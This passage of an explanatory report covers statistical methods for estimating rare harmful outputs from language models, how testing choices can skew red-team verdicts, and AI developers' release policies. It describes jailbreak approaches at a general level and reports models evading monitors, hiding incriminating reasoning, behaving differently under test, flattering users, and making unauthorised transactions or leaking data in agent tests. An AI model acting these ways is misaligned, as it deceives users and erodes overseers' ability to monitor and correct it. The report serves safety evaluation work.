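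### Giving rare harms more of the test

Stratified sampling means dividing conversations into groups, testing each group, and weighting the results by each group's share of real use. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about weapons. A random sample of 30,000 conversations would include only about three of them. If the team instead sends 3,000 weapons requests and sees no failures, the upper bound on that group's failure rate is 0.1%. Weapons failures would then make up at most one in 10 million of all conversations. Random sampling would need 30 million clean conversations to establish the same bound.

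The calculation assumes that the team knows each group's share and that its test requests resemble the real ones. Attackers can make both assumptions false. If a jailbreak spreads on a forum, weapons requests may become ten times as common within a day, and they will use wording the team never tried.

Once the groups are separate, a team can report the worst one instead of the average. Cisco similarly suggests publishing success rates for each family of attacks and blocking a model's release if it gets worse in the top three attack procedures and content types. The worst category's measured failure rate is noisy, though. Suppose all 12 categories have a true failure rate of 0.1% and the team sends 1,000 prompts in each. There is a 63% chance that at least one category shows three or more failures, which makes it look at least three times as bad as it is. Testing that category again with new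 prompts would usually show whether its failure rate is really that high.

The result also depends on the choice of categories. If a developer merges "nerve agents" with "household chemicals", the combined failure rate can be low even when the rate for nerve agents is high.

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average loss across the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. The table compares two invented models over 100,000 conversations. The first produces 6,000 insults, each with a harm of 1, and the second has one severe failure with a harm of 5,000.

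| | Average harm | Average in worst 5% | Average in worst 1% | Average in worst 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 insults | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One severe failure | 0.05 | 1 | 5 | 500 |

The second model looks slightly better on average, equally bad at 5% and 500 times worse at 0.01%. Cut-offs of 5% and 1% are common in finance but far too coarse for a failure this rare, because nearly all of the "worst" conversations they select are harmless. When every failure fits inside the tail, the measure equals the expected harm divided by the size of the tail, so it ranks such models in the same order as expected harm does.

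The measure also needs real amounts of harm instead of ratings from 1 to 5, and enough data for the tail to contain several results. With 1,000 probes, for example, the worst 0.01% is a tenth of one probe. Anyone who has already seen the results can tune the cut-off, just as they can tune the weights in a sum.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A failed attack can still provide information about rare failures. A prompt that a model refuses 999 times and complies with once is more worrying than one it refuses a million times, but testing each once would probably produce two refusals. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such differences in the chance of compliance to predict failures at a much larger scale than the test.

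For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases. Theory about extreme values suggests this relationship, where p(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, and C and k are constants:

−log p(n) = C × n^(−k)

The researchers estimate C and k from the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend the curve to larger n. With invented numbers, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 works once in 10,000 tries, or 10^(−4), and the riskiest in 1,000 works once in 1,000 tries, or 10^(−3). The exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by the same ratio with each further tenfold increase:

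| Number of prompts | Exponent | Success rate of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (tested) | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.69 | 2.1% |

No prompt in the test worked more than once in 1,000 tries, but the developer can expect one of the first 100,000 prompts to work about once in 50 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the results for up to 90,000 other prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse tests.

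Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest prompt were that close, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so even being wrong by a large factor often made little practical difference. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the extremes. This is an advantage because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

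Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked for a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would work more than half the time.

The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. Their longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. They expect the approach to extend to billions of prompts, but a curve fitted to ten points could easily be inaccurate at that scale.

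### Estimating very small probabilities

Later work has tried to make the underlying probabilities cheaper to measure. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which means sampling from a source where the rare event is common and then correcting for the difference. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collect its answers and give each harmful answer this weight:

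weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe model

Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each of those answers is 1,000 times less likely under the original. Among 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful and each counts as 0.001, so the original's estimated rate of harmful answers is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original 500 times would probably find no harmful answers. In the researchers' tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

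The unsafe version must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. Researchers can guarantee this by mixing some of the original model into the unsafe one. But 500 samples may still not include an answer that remains very rare in the mixture, which makes the estimate too low. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers seldom have.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, using only prompts and answers. To estimate how often a model writes extremely long answers, RareTrap finds the prompts that produce the longest answers, generates similar prompts, keeps the longest answers from those, and repeats the process. If each stage keeps the top tenth, five stages reach an event with a probability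 of 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. The researchers estimated such probabilities for 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations.

This works for length because an answer can be somewhat too long. Harmful help may not increase so gradually, since a model might refuse every variation of a request until one gets a complete answer. The stages would then have no partial failures to build on. RareTrap also generates its prompts from another model's vocabulary, not from real conversations, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the results don't estimate how often something happens in use.

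Researchers also need a way to check such small estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring method for probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where ordinary sampling takes too much compute. According to the paper, jailbreaks can make these failures much more common.

An accurate probability for one prompt may be a poor guide to the next attacker's chance of success. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even with no intent to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. If a request works once in a million tries and a new wording makes it 1,000 times more likely to work, an attacker needs about 1,000 tries, which a script can automate.

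Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecasts after release, using the highest elicitation probability in recent traffic to estimate how much longer a deployment can run at low risk. These forecasts would reflect the prompts attackers are currently trying, but a developer would have to sample many answers to each suspicious prompt to measure its elicitation probability.

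## How can a verdict be tilted before any rule is applied?

A team can report every number honestly and still get the verdict it wants, because it also decides what to test, how hard to attack and what to call a finding. These choices affect the result of every rule. Few of them require bad faith, since somebody has to make them and several options are usually defensible.

### Choosing the probes and the budget

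Adding easy probes lowers a success rate. Suppose 10 of 200 carefully written attacks succeed, a rate of 5%. If the team adds 1,800 crude requests that the model always refuses, the rate falls to 0.5%, and the prevalence rating on the scale for findings A to D drops from 2 to 1.

Harmless probes make a model look less safe than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, one of which asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten requests about political activity would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly fine in two. The study that introduced the set had reported a success rate above 80% in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

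The number of tries matters at least as much. The earlier study reported that Llama 2 7B complied with 31% of the same 160 requests when asked once. Chouldechova and colleagues made each request 50 times without any jailbreak, with the model's randomness set high, and got at least one success for 83%. They used a different judge, so the number of tries may not explain the whole gap.

Changing the attacks' budgets can also reverse their ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model. One wraps the request in nested science-fiction scenes, and the other keeps rewriting it. The story attack succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer per request, and the rewriting attack succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When each was allowed at most five answers, the story attack succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from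 five parallel searches to one, which probably hurt it further. Unequal budgets seem to be common, since *Fair ASR* (2026) notes that many evaluations leave each attack on its original search settings.

Teams can also keep testing until they like the result. A run of 500 attempts has a 37% chance of missing the weapons help (A). If the team may repeat a failed run and report only the last one, it has a 75% chance of getting a clean result within three runs, without fixing anything.

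Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, in which case even well-chosen probes can give a misleading rate.

### One finding or twelve

Suppose the private-data leak (B) turns up in 12 of 240 attempts, each time with a different wording. The wordings use three tricks, with four wordings per trick, and all of them work because the chatbot can read customer records it doesn't need. The team could record this as one, three or twelve findings.

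One possible gate holds the release if there are three or more severity-4 findings. Another holds it if severity times prevalence times exploitability is 20 or more for any finding. Each success rate here is the share of all 240 attempts that succeeded.

| Grouped by | Findings | Success rate of each | Product of each | Count gate | Product gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 1 | 5% | 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 | Pass | Hold |
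| Trick | 3 | 1.7% | 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 | Hold | Hold |
| Wording | 12 | 0.4% | 4 × 1 × 3 = 12 | Hold | Pass |

A developer who wants to pass benefits from merging findings under the count gate and splitting them under the product gate. Grouping by cause is probably the most useful for engineers, because one repair then closes one finding. But someone has to investigate the cause first, usually the developer's own staff. Reporting "12 of 240 attempts" beside the findings helps, since that figure is the same however the team groups them.

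Software security has the same difficulty. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) describes a published vulnerability, CVE-2024-20509, that covers both an attack needing precise timing and a much easier one. Raters who focus on different attacks give it different scores.

Someone also has to decide whether a failure counts at all. Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*, describes a bug that could make curl accept the wrong security certificate, but only for a web address starting with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow. The curl team decides which of its own bugs count as vulnerabilities. It fixed this one in December 2025 and rated it "lower than LOW", so the bug never got an entry in the public CVE list. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that rules on such disputes. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three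 times and sided with the project on 24 June 2026, more than four months after the appeal.

Stenberg's argument for leaving such bugs out is reasonable, because every entry creates patching work for many companies. But a developer could use the same discretion to drop an awkward finding, and an appeal that takes four months would come too late for most release decisions.

### Who assigns the severity

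For years, many software flaws received two CVSS scores, one from the organisation that published the flaw, often the vendor, and one from the US National Vulnerability Database. Zhang and colleagues compared the two scores for 43,997 vulnerabilities and found that they differed for 26,931 (61%).

This doesn't show that vendors skew their scores. They often know things that the database's analysts don't, and many public descriptions are too short to determine the rating. A flaw can also be less dangerous in one product than in another, for instance if a Linux distributor turns on an extra protection by default.

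Red Hat scored a 2019 flaw in runC, a tool that runs software in isolated containers, at 7.7, while the database scored it at 8.6. The scores differ because Red Hat considered the attack more complex. Two analysts who had carried out the attack agreed with the database on complexity, but thought the attacker needed far more privileges than either source had assumed.

Some of the disagreement is plain inconsistency. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft flaws with the same description, type and affected product. Microsoft's ratings differed within 75 of these groups, and the database's ratings differed within 62.

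Incentives may still play a part. Companies that run bug bounties were especially likely to disagree with the database about how much damage a flaw does, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers may stress the damage to qualify for a reward. Art Manion told TechTarget that vendors' complaints about high scores probably mix fair technical points with other agendas.

The two sources appear to agree more than they used to. Before 2025, 48% of the publishing organisations typically differed from the database on at least one metric, and since then 16% have. But this measure counts a flaw that the database left unscored as agreement, so missing database scores may explain part of the fall. Missing scores are likely to become more common, because NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April the database would no longer routinely score flaws that already had a score. Anyone who wants a second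 score must now request it by email.

AI developers face even less outside checking. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, developers often grade jailbreak reports by unpublished rubrics, so one company might give its top severity rating to a jailbreak that another considers minor. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. Even FAR.AI finds that labs dispute severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Some reports may get no grade. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

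This is one side's account, and outside researchers benefit from high ratings just as developers benefit from low ones. The account is hard to check because OpenAI and Anthropic both require confidentiality agreements for their bounties on weapons-related jailbreaks.

Outsiders can add to the pressure by judging companies on how many failures they report. Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) warns against rewarding companies for reporting the fewest failures, since a high count may only mean that a company tested more thoroughly. Its example is 500 harmful outputs, which would be 50% of 1,000 attempts but 0.005% of 10 million. The Coalition represents technology companies, which would benefit if nobody held high counts against them, but the arithmetic is correct.

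### How far judges of harm agree

Human raters often agree fairly well about harm. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports agreement of 0.80 among its raters, apparently measured as kappa, though this fell to 0.53 for answers from Claude Sonnet 3.5. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), most disagreements were between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and raters almost never chose opposite ends of the scale. This pattern is reassuring for a gate that depends only on the top rating. But the 2025 study also found notable disagreement about the most harmful answers from another model, Pixtral 12B.

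Even moderate disagreement gives a team room to choose. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, had two annotators label each of 525 prompt-and-answer pairs. They agreed on 382, of which 67 were harmful, and disagreed on 143. A fifth rater then judged 57 of the disputed pairs harmful. The same labels can produce four different harm rates:

| Treatment of disputed pairs | Harm rate |
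|---|---|
| Count them as harmless | 12.8% |
| Leave them out | 17.5% |
| Let the fifth rater decide | 23.6% |
| Count them as harmful | 40.0% |

Wording can also sway raters who lack the expertise to judge the content. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports 100-point swings in harm ratings when the same dangerous content was worded differently.

Automated judges leave much more room to tilt a verdict. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. Its measured success rate was 96.0% using a check that searches only for refusal phrases, but 2.7% using the AI judge from their repeated-request test. The higher figure is clearly misleading, because many of the supposed successes were responses that only translated the request back into English.

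More sophisticated judges disagree too. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recent judges differed by about 30% in the success rates they gave for two models. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) had six AI judges assess the same answers. They agreed more on violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance, where Claude Haiku 4.5 called most answers unsafe and the others didn't. A team that picks its judge after seeing the results can therefore largely determine its verdict. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automated judges on identical outputs and found one case where the choice of judge changed which model looked more robust.

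Using the same judge for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge could catch 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flag 16% of its harmless ones. On the second system, it could catch 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flag 30% of the harmless ones. The measured failure rates would then be 46% and 60%.

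*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four AI judges with 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance on average. The test was hard because people labelled only answers that another AI judge had already flagged, which left out most of the obvious refusals. But these flagged answers are where a red team most needs a reliable judge. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, since they were sometimes almost unanimous but wrong.

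Collecting several flagged answers for each request, instead of stopping at the first, helped. If each flagged answer independently has a 20% chance of being truly harmful, ten of them have an 89% chance of including at least one that is.

### Commitments before the test

The most direct protection is to write down the choices before anyone sees a result. A plan would cover the aggregation rule and its weights, the source of the probes, the number of tries, the stopping point, the judge, and how to treat disputed labels and group failures. The team should give a dated copy to someone outside the project, since it could otherwise quietly revise the plan.

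Such a plan would rule out most of the manoeuvres above, but a developer could still commit in advance to a bad choice, such as 50 easy probes. Nguyen and colleagues recommend stating the budget and, where possible, reporting results at several budgets, which would make a small budget conspicuous. They didn't test whether such reporting changes anyone's conclusions, so the case for it is mostly logical.

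Held-out probes, which the developer has not seen, protect the retest after a fix. Suppose the developer trains the chatbot to refuse the 12 wordings that leaked private data. Rerunning the same 240 probes will probably give a clean result, even if other wordings still leak data. If the team has kept back 120 probes with new wordings and the model still leaks data in 5% of attempts, the chance that none of the 120 leaks data is only 0.2%. But a developer who sees which held-out probes failed can train on those too, which leaves fewer for later retests.

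Independent graders need good access to the evidence, as the disagreements over vulnerability scores suggest. Otherwise a better-informed developer can dismiss their ratings, sometimes rightly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a public rubric detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, with appeals to an independent expert. A developer could override the expert only if its leadership signed off, and the overrides would appear in published statistics. Consistently low grading would then damage the developer's reputation.

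If the team publishes the full table of findings beside the verdict, readers can regroup the failures or try another rule. Chouldechova and colleagues found that flawed comparisons often can't be corrected afterwards unless the team kept very detailed records. For each finding, the table could show the number of attempts and successes, the judge, each grader's severity rating and any later changes. It shouldn't include working jailbreaks for dangerous material, but the team could show those jailbreaks to a trusted reviewer.

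### Room to follow a discovery

Fixed plans can keep testers from finding the worst failures, which they often discover by following up something odd. The Technology Coalition warns that testing based only on static prompts may miss emerging threats, and that people can find new routes of attack that automated tests overlook. Chouldechova and colleagues value red teaming as a way to find "unknown unknowns", which nobody can list in advance. A tester who notices partway through that the chatbot leaks data when asked in Welsh should be free to leave the plan and investigate.

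A team can leave testers free to explore by dividing its budget between planned tests and open search. The planned tests supply the success rates. In the open search, testers look for whatever they like, and anything they find counts towards the verdict for its severity but has no success rate yet. The team then writes new probes for each finding to measure how often it occurs. The plan can allow additions, each with a date and a reason, but no removals. It also has to set a minimum amount of open search, because otherwise a developer could comply by giving testers a single afternoon.

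## How do AI developers decide whether to release a model?

None of the three leading Western developers publishes a formula for turning red-team findings into a release decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), testers first assess what the model can do. If it can do something dangerous enough, the company needs safeguards, and a few senior people judge whether those safeguards are adequate.

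| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | April 2025 | July 2026 | April 2026 |
| Capability thresholds | High and Critical | One for each type of threat | Tracked and Critical |
| What staff write | A report on capabilities and one on safeguards | A risk report that weighs risks against benefits | An assessment of the remaining risk, plus a safety case at the Critical level |
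| Who decides | The CEO or a delegate, advised by a committee | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Published formula | None | None | None |

These policies cover only extreme harms. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Of the four hypothetical findings, only the help with weapons (A) could reach this level. The companies handle the data leak (B), the biased hiring advice (C) and the insults (D) under other policies, so no number of insults could trigger the safeguards for extreme harms.

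### OpenAI's thresholds and committee

OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" set beforehand. Passing a threshold doesn't determine the rating by itself. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, applies what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" to all the evidence and can order deeper study, including red teaming by experts.

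Red-team findings matter again when the committee assesses the safeguards. One suggested measure is how successful attackers are with a given amount of resources, which is close to exploitability. The committee can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The CEO or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the committee, but the board can reverse it. The company's leadership appoints the committee's members.

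The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI doesn't define how much is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the policy, objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so OpenAI hasn't committed itself to much. Given a finding like A, the committee could accept or reject the safeguards without breaking any rule.

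### GPT-6 Astra: release with conditions

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. Under its policy, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted copies of the model, monitored its use of tools and paused internal work that didn't yet comply with the new safeguards. It released Astra on 3 September and confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. The release was conditional, with OpenAI monitoring Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools. The company had also announced that only a group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber capabilities at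 first.

The system card uses several of the rules from earlier sections, each in a different test. For jailbreaks spread over several turns, OpenAI uses a worst-case rule, so the model passes a series of attacks only if it resists every one. For prompt injection, it reports an average. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that came through outside content. Gray Swan, using its own attacks, estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts on Astra would succeed, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

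OpenAI uses a severity cut-off for misbehaviour in coding. It simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks, and Astra got about 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above than Sol. That is an improvement, but this kind of count can fall even when more severe flags become more common. For example, it would also fall by 53% if an old model got 100 flags at severity 3 and none higher, while a new one got 37 at severity 3 and 10 at severity 4.

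A pooled rate in the system card shows a milder version of this problem. OpenAI gave the models office tasks designed to tempt them into mistakes, with and without a policy that told them when to ask the user for confirmation:

| Unintended outcome | Astra without the policy | Astra with the policy | Sol with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 3.4% | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 6.8% | 4.3% | 7.4% |
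| Leaked data | 4.3% | 4.5% | 8.8% |
| Service disruption | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 1.7% | 1.4% | 8.4% |

The policy lowered Astra's overall rate, but data leaks and service disruptions became slightly more common. Those increases are small enough to be chance.

OpenAI doesn't combine these results into a score, and one of them supports the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to.

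Better behaviour may not make up for weaker monitoring. Suppose an old model misbehaves 100 times and monitors catch 95% of the cases, so five go unnoticed. If a new model misbehaves only 50 times but monitors catch 80%, ten go unnoticed. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, so monitoring may weaken much less in ordinary use. But anyone who approved the release had to judge whether the improvement in behaviour justified the weaker monitoring, and OpenAI doesn't explain how much improvement would be enough.

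### Anthropic's written argument

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's original policy, which matched each capability level with required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic dropped this structure in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

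Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, its staff describe the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Its Responsible Scaling Policy still has capability thresholds, but at each one a developer should provide a "strong argument" for safety instead of a fixed list of protections. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment.

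For known types of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that attackers can't "reliably, sustainably" get around their safeguards with jailbreaks. Red-team findings are evidence for or against that case. One lucky jailbreak wouldn't defeat it, but a dependable one that the developer couldn't fix would. Anthropic also wants its own red team to become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes together. That would make an internal test that found no jailbreaks more convincing, although Anthropic's policy doesn't convert the number found into a verdict.

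Claude Opus 4.6 shows why Anthropic moved away from fixed thresholds. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling it out had become difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

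This was a sensible response to a doubtful result. A yes-or-no threshold doesn't distinguish a model far below it from one that may be just below it, and Anthropic treated the second case more cautiously than its rule required. Two weeks later it adopted the new policy, which relies mostly on written arguments.

The commentator Zvi criticizes the policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that flexibility is its basic design principle and that the change broke promises people had relied on. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

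The new reports also don't coincide with releases. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but a smaller upgrade can come out between reports. Readers may therefore have to work out why Anthropic released a particular model from the model's system card and the latest risk report.

### Google DeepMind's acceptable risk

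Google DeepMind first assesses the risk a model would pose without safeguards. Under its policy, the risk is acceptable if the model reaches none of the capability levels, whatever the jailbreak results. This makes sense because a jailbreak can't extract an ability the model lacks. But if the capability tests are wrong, a dangerous model could be released before anyone checks how strong its safeguards are.

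If a model reaches a level, staff test the safeguards, partly by red teaming, and assess the risk that remains. They may consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will get access, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other companies' models can do. At the Critical level, they also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

Google's definition of the Critical level for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but Google gives no figure for the probability or size of that harm. It acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and that it balances safety with innovation.

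Google also sets alert thresholds below the Critical levels to give itself time to prepare. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google judged that the model had not reached the Critical level, released it and sped up its work on safeguards. The threshold's definition included the severity of the threat, so Google didn't have to combine a severity rating with a frequency to reach its verdict.

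Measured jailbreak rates, such as Gray Swan's figures for the newer Gemini 4 Neon, are harder to turn into a release decision. Google's policy doesn't set a rate above which it must hold back a model. Staff would have to judge whether the answers gave an attacker real help, whether other safeguards would stop the attacker, and how many people would try.

It is also unclear who makes that judgement, because the policy doesn't name the "governance function" that approves a release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, welcomes the new lower capability levels but finds the section on governance thin and external accountability limited.

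### When other companies' models are less safe

All three developers allow the argument that a release adds little risk because a rival's model is already as dangerous, but they restrict its use to different degrees.

OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm the release and find that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve a risk report if an argument based on other developers' releases plays a major role in the decision. Google lists other companies' models among the factors its staff may consider, without a special approval step.

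Repeated use of this argument could weaken safeguards across the industry, as could jailbreak ratings that use rivals' models as a baseline. OpenAI's requirement to announce any reduction in safeguards at least lets outsiders see when it happens.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after good metrics outweighed testers' doubts. This is the best-documented case of such a decision, and it involved a failure that none of these policies covers. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

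OpenAI published that account on 2 May 2025. The update combined several changes that had each looked useful. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, the automated evaluations looked good. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. But some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of its launch evaluations measured it.

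OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's unease, and it went with the numbers. It finished rolling out the update on 25 April, and users soon posted examples of absurd praise from the model. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later said that launching the update had been the wrong decision.

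The A/B test deserved much less weight than it got, because people tend to like flattery. Suppose a sycophantic model has an 80% chance of doing well in such a test and an equally capable, honest model has a 70% chance. A good result then multiplies the odds that the model is sycophantic by 80/70, or about 1.14, which makes sycophancy slightly more likely. The test was reasonable evidence that users enjoyed the model, but it gave no reason to dismiss the testers' worry.

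A scoring formula would probably have led to the same mistake. The testers' unease had no success rate or severity rating, so a weighted sum would have left it out. A worst-case rule would also have missed it unless someone had rated "slightly off" as severe. Ahmad and colleagues described in 2024 how OpenAI develops automated evaluations from testers' qualitative findings. Developing an evaluation takes time, and until it exists, a person's report may be the only evidence of a new kind of failure.

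After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it can't measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to evaluate models for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let users who want to give feedback try models early.

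One bad launch doesn't show that testers' hunches are usually right. Testers may well have felt uneasy about other updates that caused no trouble, and nobody publishes those cases. A company that held every model over a vague complaint would release very little. It would be more practical to follow up such a complaint with a short, targeted test. Here, a few dozen conversations in which users proposed bad ideas might have revealed the problem.

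### Grading the policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

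| Area | Best practices combined | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

The criterion closest to red teaming is whether a company commits to looking for unknown risks, including through open-ended red teaming. Most companies scored near zero because their policies focus on categories they have already chosen, such as weapons and cyberattacks. Sycophancy would have been easy to miss under such a policy. All twelve companies also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

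These scores reflect what companies commit to in their policies, not what they do. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI often gives outside testers open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks, so a company can do this work without committing to it in its policy. Commitments still matter, because a company can quietly stop doing something it never promised to do. The scores also predate Anthropic's new policy and the latest version of Google's.

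Stelling and colleagues calculate their grades as weighted sums, so a strong area can make up for a weak one. The four figures for combined best practices average 53.75%, which suggests that each area carries a quarter of the weight. In that case, a company with no process for identifying risks could still reach 54% by scoring 72% in each of the other three areas, even though it would have no organised way of finding the risks its detailed procedures were meant to handle. The researchers limit this problem by publishing the score and the reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can check the areas they care about.

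Laws are making the wording of these policies more important. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own policy, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make vague ones that are hard to break, such as saying only that they "may consider" a pause.

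### What the EU's code requires

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to state more of their release rule in advance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models.

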